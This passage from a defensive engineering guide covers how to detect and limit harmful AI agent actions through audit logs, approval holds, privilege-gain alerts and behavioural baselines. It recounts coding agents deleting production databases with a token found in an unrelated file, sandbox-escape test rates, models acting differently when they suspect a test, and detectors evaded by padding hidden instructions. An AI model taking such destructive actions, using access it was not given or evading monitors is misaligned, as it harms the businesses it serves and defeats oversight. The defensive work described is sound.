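The database's own log could have settled the question, if it recorded commands. Investigators could look for a `DROP`, `TRUNCATE` or `DELETE` on the executives table, along with its time and account. The freeze would also have made alerting simple, because any write or schema change by the agent violated it. But that rule requires the agent to have its own account. If the agent shared the app's account, an alert on schema changes would still be useful, because a running app rarely makes them, though it would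 miss a plain `DELETE`.

Replit then began automatically separating development databases from production ones. This removes the agent's default access to live data, which is better than detecting when the agent uses it.

### PocketOS and the deleted volume

On April 24, 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its production database through one API call. Its founder, Crane, described the loss two days later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Railway, which hosted the database, published its own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab).

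The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that a credential didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files. It searched for an API token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent this command to Railway's API:

```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
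```

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. But Crane and Abdelwahab agree that it also allowed the agent to delete production volumes. It was account-scoped, the broadest kind of token Railway issues. Crane complains that Railway offered no properly limited tokens. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, but concedes that Railway's token creation process didn't make the choice obvious.

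Railway's API required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but doesn't describe discovering the deletion. The recent backups seemed to be gone too, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. Crane spent Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway recovered the database with all its data after Crane's post, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site.

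A log entry for a volume deletion in the production environment could have raised an alert, because the agent's task concerned only staging. Railway's *Audit Logs* lists event type, project, environment and actor among each entry's fields. It also gives a query that returns all event types, so customers can check whether volume deletions are included. The actor can be a user, Railway's staff or Railway's own system. An agent with a user's token would probably appear as the user, so the alert should fire for every actor.

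*Audit Logs*, from Modal, another hosting company, includes a ready-made search for volume deletions by anyone except a service account. The search could catch deletions by an agent using an employee's credential but would miss those by an agent using its own service account, so a company that runs agents should remove the exception.

A gateway that logged only the address of each request would not have helped, because Railway's API receives all such commands at one address. Requests to add a domain and to delete a volume differ only in the request body.

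### What an alert can do after a deletion

An alert about the volume would have reached Crane after the deletion had finished. Such an alert is useless if the deletion takes effect at once and no other copy exists, but a company can change both conditions. The options have different costs:

| Measure | Delay | Human attention | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft deletion | None for the agent, but the data stays until the window closes | Someone must read the alert in time, including at weekends | Overwritten data, payments and messages |
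| Row limit | Usually very short | Someone reviews legitimate bulk changes | Many small changes |
| Hold at a gateway | Until a person answers | One decision for each held call | Calls that avoid the gateway |
| Restore point | None before the change, but recovery can take hours | Someone sorts out changes made since the restore point | Effects outside the restored system |

#### Soft deletion

With soft deletion, a system hides data immediately but removes it later. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but its API gave them none. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on May 1 that the API now also gives them 48 hours.

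Delaying permanent deletion makes an alert useful with little overhead, but someone has to act on the alert before the delay ends. With a 48-hour delay, data deleted on a Friday afternoon, as in the PocketOS case, would be gone for good on Sunday afternoon. Railway's cheapest plans also keep the audit log for only 48 hours, so the evidence of the deletion could expire along with the data. The agent's credential must not allow it to bypass the delay or purge deleted data early.

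#### Row limits

A row limit stops a command that changes too many records. In the shop, a gateway could start a database transaction, run the agent's update and check how many rows changed. It would commit the change if the number was one, but cancel the transaction and keep the old addresses if it was 8,000.

The update locks the rows until the gateway decides, so a large update can briefly block other programs. The count can also be too low. If the shop has set its database to delete a customer's orders along with the customer, PostgreSQL counts the customer but not the orders. And the limit doesn't stop an agent from changing 8,000 addresses one at a time.

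#### Holding irreversible calls

A gateway can hold a call until a person approves it. This is the only one of these measures that can prevent a mistaken email or payment, but it requires the most human attention. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs without attacks and counted how often their rules would have required approval. The rules cover classes R2 to R4, plus calls that could send data out after the agent has read some. They would have required 1,904 approvals, or about 1.6 per run. If the support agent's 400 daily tickets were similar, staff would get about 630 requests a day, which would take more than ten hours to review at a minute each.

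Holding fewer calls also has a drawback, since it can let more harmful actions through. Waghmare and Sufi could identify the harmful action in 29 runs where an attack succeeded, and their rules would have held all 29 actions. A rule that held only high-severity calls would have produced 1,087 approval requests in the runs without attacks, but would have held only 9 of the 29 harmful actions. All the runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model, and nobody answered the requests, so the figures are better evidence of how much work the rules would create than of how much harm they would prevent.

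Refusing risky calls outright saves staff time but can stop the agent from doing its job. Kang and colleagues used simulated customer-service tasks to test a gate that refused calls it judged too hard to undo. In retail tasks, the average score fell for five of six models, in one case from 0.455 to 0.213. In airline tasks, it rose for four of the six, so the effect depends on the type of work. The scores measure task completion, not how much harm the gate prevented.

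The shop should therefore hold a few kinds of calls for approval, such as bulk updates, deletions without a recovery window and refunds above $100. Oswal and Cadeddu add that a gateway that refuses any call it can't check will refuse calls during its own outages, and they warn that agents often retry after a refusal. The shop should group repeated requests so that one blocked agent doesn't fill the approval queue. It also needs proof that a person gave each approval, because the hold is worthless if an agent can approve its own calls.

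#### Restore points

A restore point lets a company return a system to an earlier state. Replit's *Data recovery* now offers this for production databases, with up to 7 days of history on one plan and 28 on others. Restoring the database doesn't restore the app's code, so a customer who needs to restore both has to match their versions by hand.

Restoring a database to an earlier state also removes legitimate changes made since. If the shop restored its database at 16:00 to its state at 14:00, it would lose two hours of orders. Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem with files, where restoring a whole saved copy erased another person's later edits. Merging the saved copy with the newer file preserved edits made to different paragraphs, but a person still had to resolve overlapping edits. It is safer to restore the database as a separate copy and use it to repair only the damaged records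 in the live database.

The restored database can also be out of sync with other companies' systems. After PocketOS restored its old copy, some newer customers were still paying through the payments company Stripe but had no account in the database.

Restore points are useless if the agent can delete them. In February 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, destroyed a production system while the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using it to update a website. Fortune (2026) traced this to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to tell what was safe to delete. The automated snapshots were also deleted, as Grigorev recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, and recovery took about 24 hours with Amazon's help. Such accidents still happen with newer models. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken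 a production database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. At least one copy should be stored where no credential within the agent's reach can delete it.

### A refund loop below the limit

None of these measures would stop a series of small refunds that each look correct. Suppose the invented shop has a script that opens a ticket whenever a courier loses a parcel. One night, a bug makes the script open a ticket for every parcel delivered last month. The support agent refunds one $60 order every 30 seconds.

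Every refund is below $100, every ticket has the right customer and order, and no order gets two refunds. The fault shows only in the running total, which grows by $7,200 an hour. If nobody noticed for eight hours, the shop would pay out 960 refunds, or $57,600. Surapani and colleagues identify limits on combined actions as one of the two main unsolved problems in controlling what agents may do.

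In this shop, about one ticket in ten normally leads to a refund, and the average refund is $40. That makes about $1,600 a day, or $67 an hour. The highest total for any hour in the past month was $400. The shop chooses an alert at $600 in 60 minutes, which would not have fired during that month:

```sql
SELECT refunded_at, hourly_total
FROM (
  SELECT refunded_at,
         SUM(amount) OVER (
           ORDER BY refunded_at
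           RANGE BETWEEN INTERVAL '60 minutes' PRECEDING
                     AND CURRENT ROW
         ) AS hourly_total
  FROM refunds
  WHERE caller = 'support-agent'
) AS totals
WHERE hourly_total > 600;
```

For each refund, the query adds up the agent's refunds over the preceding hour. The `refunds` table should come from the payments company's log, because the harness's own log might list a successful refund as failed if the harness never received a reply.

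Ten refunds come to exactly $600, so the total passes the threshold at the eleventh, five minutes after the first. The shop has then lost $660. If the log entry takes five minutes to arrive and an employee takes another ten to stop the agent, for example by revoking its token, the agent issues 30 more refunds. The loss is then $2,460. Other thresholds change it less than one might expect:

| Hourly threshold | Refunds when the total passes it | Loss at that point | Loss 15 minutes later |
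|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 6 | $360 | $2,160 |
| $600 | 11 | $660 | $2,460 |
| $1,200 | 21 | $1,260 | $3,060 |

These figures leave out the night's ordinary refunds, which would make the alert fire slightly sooner. Lowering the threshold from $600 to $300 would save $300, but the alert would then have fired in last month's busiest hour. The 15-minute delay costs $1,800, so the shop would save more by getting its logs faster, or by having the gateway track the total and reject any refund that would take it above $600. The gateway would also block genuine refunds until someone intervened, but at normal rates that is fewer than two an hour.

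A slower loop would not trigger the hourly rule. One $60 refund every ten minutes adds only $360 an hour but costs $8,640 a day. The shop also needs a daily threshold, say $3,000. The loop's refunds and ordinary refunds together would pass that threshold after about seven hours, when the loop would have cost about $2,500.

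## Detecting gains in privilege

A single log entry showing a gain in privilege can justify an alert, whereas the shop needed a running total to notice the refund loop because each refund looked normal. The support agent doesn't need a new role or password to answer tickets, so an entry showing that it got one is worth checking even if no harm has followed.

### Events that extend an agent's reach

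Most of these events leave a record in the system that manages permissions:

| Event | Record | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| A new role or group | Microsoft's directory audit log: "Add app role assignment to service principal"; pgAudit's role class: `GRANT` | An administrator gives the agent a new job |
| A new secret or key on an application | Directory audit log: "Update application – Certificates and secrets management" | Someone replaces an expiring secret |
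| A new consent grant | Directory audit log: "Add delegated permission grant" | An employee starts using the agent |
| A switch to a stronger role | CloudTrail: `AssumeRole`; pgAudit's misc class: `SET ROLE` | The agent gets its usual temporary credentials this way |
| Use of a credential found in a file | The target system's log, under the name of the credential's owner | A developer told the agent to use it |
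| A request passed to a more privileged agent | The target system's log, under the second agent's name | The company divided the work this way |

When an agent uses a credential it found or asks another agent for help, nobody's permissions change, so the logs contain no entry about permissions. Detecting these events requires knowing which credentials the agent is supposed to use and who asked for each action.

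The agent often isn't the actor in the other entries either. In Red Canary's staged email case, the entry for the user's consent listed a Microsoft service as the actor. A search for changes made by agents would miss that entry, so the search also has to cover changes made to agents and their blueprints.

An agent can gain permissions without any visible change to its own identity. Datadog's *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains that a blueprint can pass on delegated permissions to every agent identity made from it. Microsoft adds these permissions when it issues a token and doesn't show them on the agent identities. A company therefore has to monitor grants to the blueprint principal, the blueprint's own account in the company's directory.

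### Why these events are rare for most agents

The invented support agent makes about 432,000 calls in 90 days to look up customers, update tickets and issue refunds, none of which requires a change of permissions. If administrators change its access once a month, an alert on every change will fire about 12 times a year, and someone can check each alert against the administrators' records. By contrast, the rule for customer records produced about four alerts a day before the shop added an exception for presents.

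This means that few of the alerts will be false alarms, and staff can check them all. But even a correct alert may come from an administrator's ordinary change, so most alerts may not reveal an attack.

Some agents cause such events as part of their job. An agent that sets up accounts for new employees routinely assigns roles, and one that deploys software may create keys. Many cloud agents switch roles whenever they start a task, so only a switch to an unfamiliar role is informative. In Microsoft's system, blueprint principals can create agent identities by default because that is one of their main functions.

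Programs that replace expiring secrets are another exception. trackr.live's *Service Principal Credential Adds Are the Entra Persistence Move*, a practitioner's blog post, warns that they can produce dozens of entries a day in a heavily automated company. It recommends alerting when an account adds a credential for the first time, or the first time in 90 days. This advice is based on experience rather than measurement, but it avoids treating every new secret as equally suspicious.

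### A development agent that changed a production blueprint

On May 7, 2026, the day before the staged email, Graeber staged a gain in privilege in Microsoft Entra. An agent identity called Agent001, acting without a user, added a client secret (a password for software) to "Prod Agent Identity Blueprint". Agent001 came from another blueprint, "Dev Agent Identity Blueprint - NOT FOR PROD".

A blueprint's secret works for every agent identity made from it. According to Datadog, a blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each company's directory, including the directories of other companies that use it. Compass Security confirmed in a test that credentials can be added only to the blueprint, so a company can watch for new credentials on its blueprints instead of on every agent.

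#### The directory audit log

The directory audit log recorded the change at 17:42:24 UTC. The entry named Agent001 and the production blueprint, and listed the blueprint's secrets before the change (one) and after it (two). Microsoft doesn't record the new secret separately, so an analyst has to compare the two lists to identify it.

The entry did not identify Agent001 as an agent. Its "agentType" field was set to "notAgentic", and the field for the agent's blueprint was empty. Microsoft had also marked the production blueprint "notAgentic". A rule that searched this log for changes made by agents or to their blueprints would therefore have missed the event. The entry had no IP address, but it did list the calling software as PowerShell on a Mac.

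#### The Graph activity log

The directory entry shared no identifier with the other logs. Graeber had to search the Graph log by time, agent and type of operation.

The search returned a request at 17:41:25 from the address 51.3.97.221. It also showed the role that allowed Agent001 to make the request, `AgentIdentityBlueprint.AddRemoveCreds.All`, which permits adding and removing blueprint credentials.

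The web address in the Graph request contains the identifier of the development blueprint, but the directory entry matched to it records a change to the production blueprint. This mismatch, which Graeber doesn't mention, means the Graph record may belong to a different request that Agent001 made about a minute earlier. If so, it shows where the agent was calling from and what role it had, but it isn't the record of the change to production. An analyst who has to match records by time should also check that they have the same target.

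#### The sign-in log

The Graph and sign-in records did share the token identifier, in the same two fields as for the staged email ("SignInActivityId" and "UniqueTokenIdentifier"). The sign-in record listed Agent001 as an agent identity and included the identifier of the development blueprint.

Graeber also retrieved the blueprint's own sign-in. It had used an older secret, not the one that Agent001 added. The full sequence was:

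| Time (UTC) | Log | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 17:39:27 | Sign-in | The development blueprint signs in |
| 17:39:28 | Sign-in | Agent001 gets an access token |
| 17:41:25 | Graph activity | Agent001 requests a new secret |
| 17:42:24 | Directory audit | The production blueprint has a new secret |

Graeber's post says Agent001 signed in 56 seconds before the directory entry, but the timestamps are 2 minutes and 56 seconds apart. An analyst who searched only the minute before the directory entry would have missed the sign-in.

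The sign-in log would record the new secret's identifier whenever someone used it, so a company can also set an alert for its first use. Datadog's published detection rule *Azure agent identity authenticated with a client secret* is broader and detects agent identities that sign in with any client secret. In Graeber's test, the blueprint used a secret but Agent001 used another type of credential, so such a rule has to cover blueprints too.

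#### Whether Microsoft has filled the missing fields

Graeber suggested that the fields were missing because Entra Agent ID was still in public preview. But according to the release note described earlier, it became generally available in April 2026, before the test, so that may not be the reason.

Microsoft documents values that would have identified both parties, "agenticAppInstance" for Agent001 and "agenticApp" for the production blueprint. Microsoft had already published this documentation in May, so it isn't evidence of a later fix. A company can check whether the problem has since been fixed by having a test agent make a harmless change and reading the resulting entry.

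Until the fields are reliable, the company can look up the actor's identifier in the directory, which shows whether it belongs to an agent. Keeping a list of agents' identifiers is better than looking each one up, because the list can also include agents that have since been deleted.

#### Who can make such a change

Agent001 could change the production blueprint because it had the `AddRemoveCreds.All` role. Graeber recommends granting this role only to privileged identities, such as people with the Agent ID Administrator role, which is meant for managing agents. An agent that answers tickets or tests software has no obvious need for `AddRemoveCreds.All`.

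An owner can also make such a change. Blueprints, blueprint principals and agent identities can each have an owner, who is responsible for managing them. Graeber warns that an owner can tamper with these objects and sign in as them, regardless of the owner's other roles. A review that covered only administrators would therefore miss some of the people who can add a secret. The company should also monitor changes of owner, since becoming an owner is a gain in privilege.

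Microsoft prevents agents from holding some of the strongest roles, but Datadog found that they can still be Exchange Administrators, who manage email, or Azure DevOps Administrators, who manage software development systems. The company using the agents therefore has to decide whether each of these assignments makes sense.

### How often models use access they were not given

The agent that deleted PocketOS's volume used a token it had found in an unrelated file. Anthropic has tested how often its models use access that nobody gave them. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an evaluation that gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, when something outside the sandbox would help it finish the task.

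Anthropic's Siren test has 26 weakened sandboxes and more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*. The tasks are in software development and operations, and the bait is a credential, a file or a service that resembles the internet. The model never gets permission to leave the sandbox. Some scenarios add pressure, such as a deadline. To prevent real accidents, each weakened sandbox is inside a second one with no outside connection, according to a Wired passage quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026).

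According to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), Anthropic distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without reasonable authorisation. The results depend heavily on which of these is counted. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside in 21–32% of scenarios, but their rate of use without reasonable authorisation was only 0.6–1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5.

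In a separate evaluation of more than 1,800 scenarios, Faisal reports, Anthropic measured how often models used credentials, files or other material from outside:

| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside material |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

These rates can't predict how often a deployed agent will do this. At 3.1%, the support agent would use outside material on about 12 of its 400 daily tickets, but that assumes every ticket comes with a gap in the sandbox and something useful outside it. The models in Siren also ran without the safeguards Anthropic includes in its products.

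A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. In 43% of transcripts from a separate audit of Mythos 5.2, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a substantive choice, according to Anthropic figures cited in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The post objects that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. O'Rahilly told Wired that other experiments suggest Claude behaves more responsibly when it thinks a scenario is real. If that also applies to Siren, its rates are too high by an unknown amount.

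Figures from real use are much lower, though they measure something else. Anthropic reports in a document covering Mythos 5.1 that certain unwanted actions, including disabling checks, appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is one output from a model, and a task can require hundreds. Anthropic also reports in the same document that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files beyond its environment, so this behaviour isn't confined to Siren.

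Operators will probably find the effect of instructions more useful than the rates. Faisal reports that describing the sandbox and giving the model six rules about its limits made it 68–96% less likely to reach outside it. One rule was to stop and say so when the task required something the model didn't have. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or that told it to search thoroughly, reduced the rate by 23 to 26 percentage points for five of six models. Removing deadlines and warnings about failure changed it by at most 6 points. An operator who writes "you have full control of this server" may therefore encourage the agent to use any password it finds there.

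#### Decoy credentials

A company can use bait to detect this behaviour as well as to test for it. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) recommends planting honeytokens, which are decoy credentials, and combining them with hooks that let other software intervene while the model is running. The aim is to detect and stop an agent that exceeds its scope.

The invented shop could leave a decoy payments key in an old configuration file. If the support agent used a real key from that file, the payments log would show an ordinary refund under the key owner's name, but an attempt to use the decoy would stand out.

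An attempt to use the decoy key also has to leave a record that identifies the key. If the shop invents a random string, the payments company may log only "invalid key", not which key was tried. A gateway configured to look for the decoy's value can identify it. Alternatively, the shop could use a genuine key with no permissions as the decoy, if the payments company offers such keys and logs refused calls by key.

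### Two detection rules

The first rule looks for changes in the directory that extend the reach of an agent:

```
WATCHED = identifiers of all agent identities,
          blueprints and blueprint principals

for each new entry in the directory audit log:
    gain = the entry adds a secret or key,
           assigns a role, group or owner,
           or grants consent
    if gain
       and (actor is in WATCHED or target is in WATCHED)
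       and no approved change matches the actor,
           target and operation:
        alert
```

The rule uses the company's own list of identifiers, so it would have fired on Graeber's entry despite the "notAgentic" labels. It would also have fired earlier, when Agent001 received the role that let it add secrets. The earlier alert would have been more valuable because there was still time to remove the role.

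Removing a secret can produce the same type of log entry as adding one, so the rule has to compare the lists of secrets before and after the change to find additions. An approval for a program that replaces secrets should cover only the applications it maintains. Otherwise, an attacker who took over that program could add secrets to any application without triggering an alert.

A company with no record of approved changes can use trackr.live's 90-day rule instead. But an attacker's first addition would make the next one look familiar unless the company counts only additions that someone has reviewed.

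The second rule looks for an agent using somebody else's credential:

```
for each sign-in or API call from an address
that only the support agent uses:
    if the credential is a decoy:
        alert at once
    else if the account or key behind the call
            is not on the support agent's list:
        alert
```

The rule checks the account or key rather than the access token because the agent may get a new token every few minutes. It should include refused calls, since a decoy may never produce a successful call. The rule works only if the agent has its own network address. If the accounting job runs on the same server, for example, the rule will fire every night when that job signs in.

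Elastic's *Entra ID User Sign-in with Unusual Client*, a published rule for user accounts, alerts when a user and a client program appear together for the first time within a set period, so it doesn't need a list. Elastic labels the rule as high-noise. Graeber expects an agent's address and software to vary less than a person's, so the rule should produce fewer false alarms for agents.

Elastic's rule runs every five minutes and searches the previous nine minutes, so it can still catch records that arrive up to four minutes late. The shop needs a longer overlap if its payments records take an hour to arrive. The shop also has to check that the records arrive at all, because a rule that searches an empty table never fires. For example, Microsoft doesn't send sign-in records for software accounts to a company's log workspace until an administrator turns this on.

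### Requests to a more privileged agent

Neither rule detects an agent that gets a more privileged agent to act for it. Suppose the shop also has a billing agent that can refund any amount. The support agent reads a ticket with hidden instructions and asks the billing agent to refund $900. The billing agent issues the refund with its own credential, and no permissions change.

This is the confused deputy problem again, with the support agent using the billing agent's authority to exceed its own $100 limit. If the payments company logs the whole chain of actors, the invented entry could be:

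```
15:10:32 refund order=7902 amount=900 actor=billing-agent prior_actor=support-agent
```

Under the token exchange standard, the payments API can't refuse the refund based on the earlier actor, so the billing agent's harness, or a gateway in front of it, has to apply the support agent's limit before the call goes out.

An alert could check whether each agent in the chain was allowed to take the action on its own, and here the $100 limit would trigger it. But companies often create a second agent because the first shouldn't have the second's permissions, so this check would also flag legitimate requests. The shop should list the exceptions it wants, such as refunds above $100 that a person has approved.

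The chain will be missing if the support agent makes its request in plain text, such as by writing "please refund $900" in a ticket comment that the billing agent later reads. The payments log would then name only the billing agent. The ticketing system would still show who wrote the comment, so the shop could match the two records by ticket number if the billing agent's harness had saved it with the refund.

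## Setting alert thresholds and using behavioural baselines

A fixed rule works only if somebody knows in advance what the agent must not do, such as opening a stranger's record or adding a secret to a blueprint. A monitor can also compare new activity with a behavioural baseline, which describes an identity's normal activity. This can catch actions nobody wrote a rule for, but it flags anything unusual, and most of the unusual things an agent does in 400 tickets a day are harmless.

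### Building a baseline for one agent

The invented shop could start with the joined logs from a month in which it knows of no incident. In 30 days the support agent handles about 12,000 tickets and makes about 144,000 calls. A month covers several weekends and one month-end, but not the Christmas rush, so the shop should expect extra alarms in December. These are features it could extract, with invented values:

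| Feature | Normal for the support agent | Worth noticing |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Customer, order and ticket tables | A first read of the staff table |
| Order of calls | Looks up the order, then refunds it | A refund with no order lookup |
| Arguments | Refunds averaging $40 | Ten refunds of exactly $99 |
| Volume | About 12 calls per ticket | 90 calls on one ticket |
| Hour | Calls rise and fall with new tickets | Steady calls at 03:00 and no new tickets |

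Time of day is less informative for an agent than for a person, because an agent can work all night. Comparing the number of calls the agent makes with the number of tickets arriving is more useful.

The monitor then has to combine the features into one score. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, does this for the last 20 calls. The features are how often each tool appears, how much its arguments vary, and the timing between calls. The score is their distance from normal:

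D = √((φ − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (φ − μ))

Here φ lists the current feature values and μ lists their normal averages. Σ describes how much each feature normally varies and how the features vary together, and λI is a small correction that keeps the calculation stable when there is little data. A deviation counts more if the feature is normally steady.

To set an alert threshold, the shop can score a second month of normal calls and choose the value that 99% of the scores fall below. The false-alarm rate will then be about 1%, as long as the agent keeps behaving as it did that month.

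Shavit tried two kinds of baseline, one that learned from earlier sessions and one that learned only from the current session. The second kind began scoring at the 20th call, and in sessions of about 20 calls it did little better than chance. A support ticket takes about 12 calls, so a baseline that started afresh with each ticket would never begin scoring. The shop would need the kind that learns from earlier sessions.

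The shop also has to choose between one baseline for the whole agent and one for each type of task. A refund is normal for the support agent but odd on a ticket about a change of address, and a single baseline would not show the difference. Separate baselines each have less data, however. If one ticket in 1,000 concerns a product recall, a month contains only 12. A reasonable compromise is to track volume and hours for the whole agent, and resources, order of actions and arguments for each common type of ticket. The shop should work out the type from its own records rather than let customers choose it from a menu, because a customer could choose the type with the loosest baseline.

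Attackers can also manipulate some of the features that detectors use. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that relied partly on the length of the text returned by tools. When they added 1,200 characters to each hidden instruction, one detector's detection rate fell from 77% to 3%. They didn't check whether the longer instructions would still have fooled an agent. Even so, a baseline should give little weight to features of text that outsiders can write.

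### Why agents are harder to profile than people or scripts

The shop's nightly accounting script makes the same calls in the same order, so any new call is worth checking. Employees are less predictable, but they work slowly, keep regular hours and usually do the same job for months.

Like a script, an agent runs from the same servers with the same software each time, but its calls vary more because a model chooses them. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that directs patients to clinic departments. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress, the agent may call the orthopaedics tool before or after the psychiatry tool, and both orders are normal.

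An agent's behaviour also depends on what strangers send it. A bad batch of kettles could triple the support agent's refunds in a day without any change to the agent. When the shop replaces the model, much of the agent's behaviour can change at once, which rarely happens with an employee.

### How many alarms would be false

Suppose one of the 48,000 calls the support agent makes every ten days is bad, and the monitor detects 90% of bad calls and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. Over ten days, the monitor raises about 480 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 real ones, so roughly one alarm in 530 is real. At five minutes per alarm, staff would spend four hours a day checking about 48 alarms and find a bad call about every 11 days.

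The share of alarms that are real is:

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

π is the share of calls that are bad, here 1 in 48,000. T is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would barely help, since one alarm in 481 would then be real. Lowering the false-alarm rate makes much more difference:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
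|---|---|---|
| 1% of calls | 48 | 1 in 534 |
| 0.1% of calls | 4.8 | 1 in 54 |
| 0.01% of calls | 0.5 | 1 in 6 |
| 0.002% of calls | 0.1 | About 1 in 2 |
| 1% of tickets | 4 | 1 in 45 |

For an alarm to have an even chance of being real, the monitor can wrongly flag only about 2 calls in 100,000. If calls were independent, the shop would need about 150,000 normal calls, or a month of the agent's work, without a single false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate was below 2 in 100,000.

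Raising alarms per ticket helps if the monitor judges each ticket as a whole and wrongly flags only 1% of them. Grouping per-call alarms by ticket doesn't keep the rate that low. If a ticket has 12 calls, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%, so staff would still have about 45 tickets a day to check. However, the monitor can only judge a whole ticket after its last call, when a refund may already have gone out.

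Abbasi and colleagues note that Axelsson described the same problem for intrusion detection in 2000. Better models will make it worse because bad calls will become rarer. Shavit used recorded runs in which a 2024 version of GPT-4o obeyed hidden instructions in 300 of 629 attacks. In a small live trial, the newer GPT-5.2 obeyed them in none of 20. If the support agent's bad calls became ten times rarer, the shop would be safer, but only one alarm in about 5,300 would be real, so staff would have even less reason to take an alarm seriously.

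### How close tested detectors come

TraceAegis learns the normal order of an agent's calls from traces recorded by a gateway. It sorts tools into levels by the order in which the agent normally calls them, treats tools on the same level as interchangeable, and cuts each trace into short units. A language model then summarises the conditions for each unit, for example that patients with knee or arm pain go to orthopaedics. TraceAegis flags a new trace if it contains an unfamiliar unit or breaks a condition.

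Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on one that submits purchase requests, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for each. Some abnormal traces had an unfamiliar sequence of calls, and others had a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. With the two models that performed best, TraceAegis detected 93–97% of the abnormal traces. The paper doesn't give a false-alarm rate, but its other figures imply that TraceAegis flagged about 3–8% of normal traces, assuming that half the test traces were normal. At that rate, the support agent would cause 12 to 32 false alarms a day.

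TraceAegis would probably do worse on the support agent, because both test agents follow set workflows. It found 132 of 140 altered sequences from a real agent that Liu and colleagues used in a company's attack exercise, but that agent also followed a set workflow, searching for software vulnerabilities in five fixed stages.

Test sets with so many attacks are common. In eleven evaluations of such detectors, Abbasi and colleagues found that attacks or anomalies made up 16–86% of the test samples. They then calculated how their own detectors would perform if attacks were rarer. One detector scored an attacked session higher than a normal one 88% of the time, but with attacks in 2% of sessions, it would raise 12 false alarms for every real one. It flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of harmless sessions that resembled attacks, so this ratio also depends on how many of a company's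 harmless sessions resemble attacks. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites a classifier with a worse false-alarm rate, 66.7% on normal data.

#### Comparing behaviour with a declared identity

A monitor can also check whether something behaves as its name suggests. *ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the processes, files and network connections on a computer. It learns how each named program normally behaves and draws a boundary around 98% of the normal examples. It raises an alarm if a program falls outside its boundary or behaves more like a different program, such as when a web server starts searching through files.

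Yan and colleagues used logs from staged attacks on systems that were also doing a lot of ordinary work. This makes the test more realistic than one with equal numbers of attack and normal traces, although none of the targets were AI agents. In one dataset, the detection system found 19 of 72 attack-related items and wrongly flagged 1,941 of 268,085 normal ones. Its false-alarm rate of 0.7% was lower than the 1% assumed for the support agent, but only about one alarm in 100 was real. A rival system raised no false alarms on the same data but found only 10 attack-related items.

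The method also needs logs from a period without attacks to learn from. It would probably be less precise for agents, because the name "support-agent" is a weaker predictor of the next call than the name of a web server is.

#### Behavioural twins

Canale and Soulis (2026) argue in *Detecting Shadow AI* that behaviour alone is sometimes not enough to identify AI agents that employees run on company laptops without approval, however good the detector. They define behavioural twins as two programs that behave identically but have different identities. For example, an agent might contact a language model and run commands, while a harmless script contacts a software library and runs the same commands. A detector that uses only behaviour must classify both the same way, so it either misses the agent or flags the script.

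One study ran 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads five times on one Windows laptop. It used two simple rules instead of a learned baseline. Both flagged programs that kept an encrypted connection open and ran shell commands. One rule found 9 of the agents and the other found 10, but each also flagged four of the nine harmless workloads, including all three that closely resembled agents. A detector that also identified the remote service found all 12 agents in most runs and flagged no harmless workloads.

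The perfect score is weak evidence because Canale and Soulis corrected their detector after seeing some of these cases, and they ran every scan within seconds of an agent starting. They acknowledge that richer features, such as the exact timing of a model's responses, might distinguish some agents from ordinary automation.

The study is about detecting whether a program is an agent, not whether an agent is misbehaving, but its argument applies to both. A refund on a stranger's order can take exactly the same calls as a legitimate one, so the monitor also needs the support ticket to tell them apart.

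#### Baselines against a plan for the task

Shavit, who works for the security vendor Silverfort, compared behavioural baselines with a check that, unlike the baselines, takes the user's task into account. Before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written, a language model reads the user's request and lists the tools and arguments the task should require. Ordinary code then compares each of the agent's calls with this list.

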